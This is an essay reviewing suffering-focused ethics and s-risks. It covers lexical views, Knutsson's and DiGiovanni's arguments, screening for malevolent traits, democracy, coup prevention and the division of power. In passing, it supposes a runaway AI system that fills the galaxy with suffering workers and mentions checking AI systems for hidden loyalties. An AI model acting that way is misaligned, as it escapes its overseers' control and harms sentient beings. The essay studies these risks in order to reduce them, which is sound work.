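Lexical views have the awkward consequence that, wherever the line between ordinary and extreme suffering falls, one pain just above it would be worse than any number of pains just below it, even if the sufferers could hardly tell the difference. A defender can reply that the line is vague, or that we should accept some odd results near it to avoid saying that enough pleasant afternoons could justify torture.

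The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The weight of suffering*, a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, gives two reasons why these views needn't favour an empty universe, even though some future lives will almost certainly be terrible. First, the line could be set at misery so dreadful that we can't be sure anyone will ever experience it. Second, a theory about which populations are better doesn't by itself determine what we should do, so other moral considerations could still rule out bringing about extinction.

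Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues from the ethics of risk instead. It may be right to drive fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. It seems much worse to endanger them just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit a "pure benefit" if it doesn't reduce anything bad. Knutsson thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering, without their consent, for someone else's pure benefit. Creating new happy people in other galaxies might be such a benefit. Preventing extinction usually isn't one, because it also saves living people from death and often from suffering.

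Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. He favours some forms of moral improvement and preventing conflicts. His view of population is more extreme than this suggests, since he writes elsewhere that the best possible population is zero and that positive welfare doesn't exist.

People who expect space settlement to increase suffering don't have to oppose it. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011, updated 2019) puts the chance that space settlement will cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. He still recommends compromise, because those who want to settle space will probably go ahead anyway, and bargaining over safeguards is more promising than a tiny chance of stopping them. The two sides could start by redirecting donations from opposing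 campaigns to a project they both support.

### The argument for working on s-risks

DiGiovanni sets out an argument for prioritising s-risks that doesn't require a lexical view. It has three premises:

1. We should try to influence the long-term future, because most of the beings we could affect will live then and we can predictably help them.
2. Reducing intense suffering should be among our top priorities.
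3. The best way to do it is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes.

He bases the last premise partly on Lukas Gloor's 2018 work on views that give priority to avoiding bad outcomes. Suppose a typical future contains 10 units of suffering and the worst plausible one contains 1,000. Turning a typical future into a perfect one prevents 10 units, and turning the worst into a typical one prevents 990. If both take the same effort, the second is better whenever the worst future is more than about a hundredth as likely as the typical one. DiGiovanni adds that future people may eliminate familiar causes of suffering, such as inherited diseases, without our help.

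DiGiovanni cites Vinding's 2020 book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* for the possibility that someone who gives suffering no special moral weight could still find it easier to reduce severe suffering than to increase good things. If few people work on s-risks, some of the easiest ways to reduce them should still be available. DiGiovanni notes that this reasoning can mislead, because many people already work on problems such as political polarisation for other reasons, and their work may also reduce s-risks.

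A donor who is unsure which moral theory is right might also prefer to prevent suffering, because people disagree about what makes a future good but nearly everyone agrees that severe suffering is bad. MacAskill instead concludes from the same uncertainty that we should keep humanity alive so that our descendants can work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that if settlers spread across the galaxy before thinking this through, they may be too far apart to act together on what they learn. Tomasik also doubts that future people will do the right thing. He expects that most people who suddenly acquired vast computing power would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

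DiGiovanni admits that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence that they will happen, and most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than suffering. For someone who counts suffering and happiness equally, this could easily be enough reason to prioritise other causes. Anyone who gives suffering more weight has to decide how far to trust a very small probability that nobody can measure.

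Some critics doubt instead that anyone can influence events so far ahead. A law that prevents a tyranny in 2040 might cause a worse one in 2400, and we have no way to check. DiGiovanni's best reply is that we may only have to predict the near future. If the world is about to settle into one of two lasting states, and one is clearly more prone to cruelty, we can try to steer the world toward the other. Otherwise, we can help later generations deal with dangers they will understand better. But the first strategy fails if the world doesn't settle soon, and even if it does, it may be hard to tell which state is more dangerous.

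In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding argues that virtue ethics can guide us when theories that depend on long-run consequences can't. A person can have reason to act compassionately without knowing how the next thousand years will turn out. This is a good reason to help people and animals who are suffering now, but it's less clear that it would lead anyone to prioritize reducing s-risks in particular.

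### Suffering as an aim and as a by-product

Althaus worries more about agential s-risks than incidental ones. But in a comment on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he says he probably worries more about incidental s-risks than the average person trying to reduce s-risks does.

He puts intended suffering first mainly because technology gives people more control over what happens. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800. If people eventually prevent every harm that nobody wants, the harms left will mainly be ones that somebody wants.

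Animals have fared differently as technology has advanced. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals that people kill for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Medicine improved because sick people and their families wanted it and could pay or vote for it, but chickens can't pay or vote for better treatment. The fall in disease is a reason to expect that powerful people will escape accidental harm, but it is little evidence about whether beings without power will.

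Digital minds might be in the chickens' position. Tomasik suggests that scientists might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals suffer, and that an AI system might rely on huge numbers of small learning processes that feel something like pain. Living things on planets capture only a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run so many minds that suffering would increase even if only a few of them were unhappy. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default if it's easy to design useful minds that don't suffer. If it's hard, the people who benefit may not bother, much as slaveholders profited from suffering they didn't specifically want.

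In his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus repeats his point that by-product suffering is easier to prevent through bargaining. He thinks altruists will probably own a non-trivial share of the universe's resources and would gladly spend some of them on such deals. This is a good reason to expect less by-product suffering, provided the altruists know about it and can reach the people causing it.

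If cruel people's chance of gaining lasting control were 0.05% instead of the 5% assumed earlier, deliberate suffering would have to be 100 times as intense as by-product suffering to matter as much. Someone who thinks 5% is much too high should probably prioritize by-product suffering, unless they expect some ruler to want suffering on a very large scale.

Whether the main risk is deliberate cruelty or suffering as a side effect affects what people should work on. Making AI systems obey their designers could stop a runaway system from filling the galaxy with suffering workers, but it would also make it easier for a cruel owner to use AI to inflict suffering. Persuading people to care about digital minds should make them treat such minds better, but DiGiovanni warns that it could also lead them to create many more of these minds, some of which might be miserable. International cooperation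 looks useful in either case, because it could reduce both wars and the pressure to cut corners on safety.

### Testing people for cruelty

The most direct way to keep cruel people out of power is to identify them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* describes a proposal by Althaus and Baumann to develop better measures of the dark tetrad traits. Institutions could then make "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies.

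A clever candidate who enjoys hurting people can deny it on a questionnaire, so a measure that resists faking would have to use evidence he can't easily control, such as confidential reports from people who have worked under him, or involuntary bodily reactions. To check that the measure works, researchers would need to try it on cruel people who are good at hiding their cruelty, and these people are very hard to find.

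Even an accurate test would make many mistakes if dangerous people are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for sensitive posts and 1% of them have dangerous traits. The test flags 90% of these people, but it also flags 5% of everyone else. All these figures are hypothetical:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Test passes them | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
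| **Total** | **100** | **9,900** | **10,000** |

Only 90 of the 585 people whom the test flags are dangerous, or about 15%. An employer who rejected all 585 would be treating 495 harmless people as dangerous, but would also cut the chance that a successful applicant is dangerous from 1% to about 0.1%.

The employer turns away 5.5 harmless people for every dangerous one, so the test is worth using only if letting in one dangerous person does more than 5.5 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a harmless one. That's plausible for a post that controls an AI system capable of taking over a country, but hard to believe for a seat on a town council, where a callous person can do little damage and plenty of other people can stop him.

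A second test for the people whom the first one flags would help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous people and about 25 of the harmless ones, so about three quarters of those it flagged would be dangerous. But someone who can fool one test can probably fool another. If most dangerous applicants knew how to fool the first test and it caught only 30 of them, about 94% of the people it flagged would be harmless and 70 dangerous people would get through.

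"Dangerous" is also too strong a word for what such a test could measure. Plenty of people with callous personalities never hurt anybody, and a test for sadism might not have flagged Himmler. The four traits don't include the belief that heretics deserve to suffer. Testing for such beliefs would mean screening people for their religion or politics, which most democracies rightly forbid.

Governments could easily abuse a test like this. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents, many of them healthy, with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them in hospitals. A ruler with malevolent traits would have strong reason to appoint examiners who would label his opponents malevolent. Screening election candidates would also take part of the decision away from voters. Using the result to justify closer supervision, with a right of appeal, would do less damage than using it to ban people.

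### Democracy, coups and access to AI

Institutions can also limit what cruel people do without anyone having to identify them. In a democracy, a cruel president has to deal with courts, journalists and elections. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that totalitarian regimes caused 60% of the deaths in its count of mass violence since 1800, other authoritarian regimes caused 30%, and democracies caused less than 3%.

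These figures probably exaggerate how much democracy itself helps. The count doesn't adjust for how few people lived in democracies for much of this period. Democracies also tend to be richer, which may be part of why they are more peaceful. Even so, the gap is large. The essay also compares the two Koreas, which have diverged since the country split in the mid-twentieth century. South Koreans are now more than 20 times wealthier and far freer.

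Readers of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Nazis came to power in a fairly liberal society and used its free speech to spread propaganda. Althaus replied that liberal safeguards, like seatbelts, can reduce a risk without eliminating it. He thinks the better evidence is how democracies behave when they do wrong. The CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public, and the United States later declassified the documents. That's a fair point about accountability, but the disclosure came much too late to help the people killed in Indonesia.

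Another reader mentioned that British officials used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about major famines. Althaus's count covers only intended deaths, so it leaves out the famines in British India. Democratic safeguards may therefore work better against intended cruelty than against neglect, especially when the victims can't vote. These safeguards would do little for digital minds unless enough voters cared about such minds.

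Defending democracy by banning fanatical parties is dangerous, because a government with that power can also ban its rivals by calling them fanatical. The essay warns that trying to deprive fanatics of all power by any means could start a war.

Coup prevention is a narrower safeguard. Companies could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and let independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. The essay describes preventing coups as particularly important. Fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but the results could be far worse if they succeed. Nobody knows how well the refusal training would work against determined plotters. It would also protect whoever is already in power. A system that refused to join any coup would have refused to help the officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. It could make an exception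 for overthrowing tyrants, but most plotters would claim that the exception applied to them.

Governments could also try to control who gets advanced AI. Training the most capable systems takes a lot of specialised computer chips, so governments could restrict chip sales. Companies could protect their models against theft. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expects measures like these to do more good than most political reforms, because autocracies with skilled hackers might otherwise steal what they can't build. This is a judgement, and the essay doesn't cite a case where such controls kept a cruel regime from power.

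Restricting access also reduces freedom and denies people benefits, since most of those it shuts out want AI for ordinary purposes. It gives more power to the people who still have access, which would do more harm than good if the main danger were a cruel person inside a leading company or government, who would have fewer rivals. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that AI companies improve their security and put stronger checks on their own leaders.

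### Dividing power instead of choosing rulers

Careful selection can't protect anyone if the selectors make a mistake, or if a kind ruler becomes cruel. This is the case for worrying less about who holds power and more about how much any one person has. Althaus has defended a similar view in his comments. He thinks the best protections against fanatics are procedural principles such as the separation of powers and the rule of law. He also worries about extreme wealth inequality, because oligarchs could use their money to undermine these protections.

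Suppose each official has a 2% chance of being willing to order mass torture. If one official rules alone, the chance is 2%. If three officials must all agree, and their wishes are independent, it falls to eight in a million:

**0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008**

But if each of the three rules their own country, the chance that at least one is willing rises to about 6%. So dividing power within a government has a very different effect from dividing the world between independent rulers, although people often recommend both as ways to disperse power.

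Shared control is a much better defence against a lone sadist than against a popular movement that wants revenge, because it works best when few people share the wish to inflict suffering. If 12% of officials believed that the state's enemies deserved torture, the chance that all three agreed would be about 0.17%. Requiring agreement would make an order to torture about 70 times less likely, compared with 2,500 times in the first case. The real improvement would be smaller, since fanatics tend to appoint each other.

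Vetoes can also protect cruelty. If any one of three officials can stop a new law, one sadist among them can block a ban on mistreating digital minds. The best arrangement might make extreme suffering hard to order and easy to stop, for example by requiring everyone's consent to order it but only one person's to stop it. But someone would still have to enforce these rules against whoever controls the army.

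### Two doubts from Buhler

In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler thinks that efforts to reduce the power of sadists could easily backfire. Publicity might spread the ideas it warns against. Since he thinks sadistic s-risks are very unlikely by default, the harm could outweigh the good if even a few people got the idea from a warning. This would apply to research papers as well as public campaigns.

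Publicity might instead convince people that sadism is terrible, and some people with sadistic urges might try harder to overcome them. Buhler suggests checking whether sadism and similar traits became more or less common after they became well known, and running experiments. Until someone does this, researchers can reduce the danger by discussing safeguards in more detail than methods. People can argue for restricting access to AI or preventing coups without mentioning hell.

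His other doubt is that even if they succeed, they could make other s-risks worse, because reducing the power of sadists usually changes other things too. Suppose a campaign keeps a cruel general out of office and brings in a competent businessman who has no interest in anyone's pain. If he quickly fills space with cheap digital workers that can suffer, total suffering might be higher than under the general.

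Spite is another example. Buhler points out that a willingness to frustrate others can be useful because it stops them from bullying you. If developers trained all vengefulness out of an AI system, a ruthless rival might threaten it repeatedly. Developers should therefore try to remove the wish for suffering without removing the ability to resist threats. Buhler thinks this requires a clearer understanding of how the two differ in practice.

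These doubts count more against some measures than others. A better personality test could spread harmful ideas, exclude innocent people and help a tyrant. Protecting an AI company's models from thieves could go wrong in fewer ways, and it's useful even if nobody ever wants to cause suffering on a large scale. DiGiovanni also prefers measures that would still help if we're wrong about the future, though he accepts that nobody knows whether narrow or broad measures are better in this respect.

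In May 2026, 80,000 Hours rated work on malevolent actors "sometimes recommended". It thinks the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer promising opportunities than for its top problems. It also knows of very little existing work. That may mean there are good projects nobody has started, or that the people who have looked haven't found much they could usefully do.
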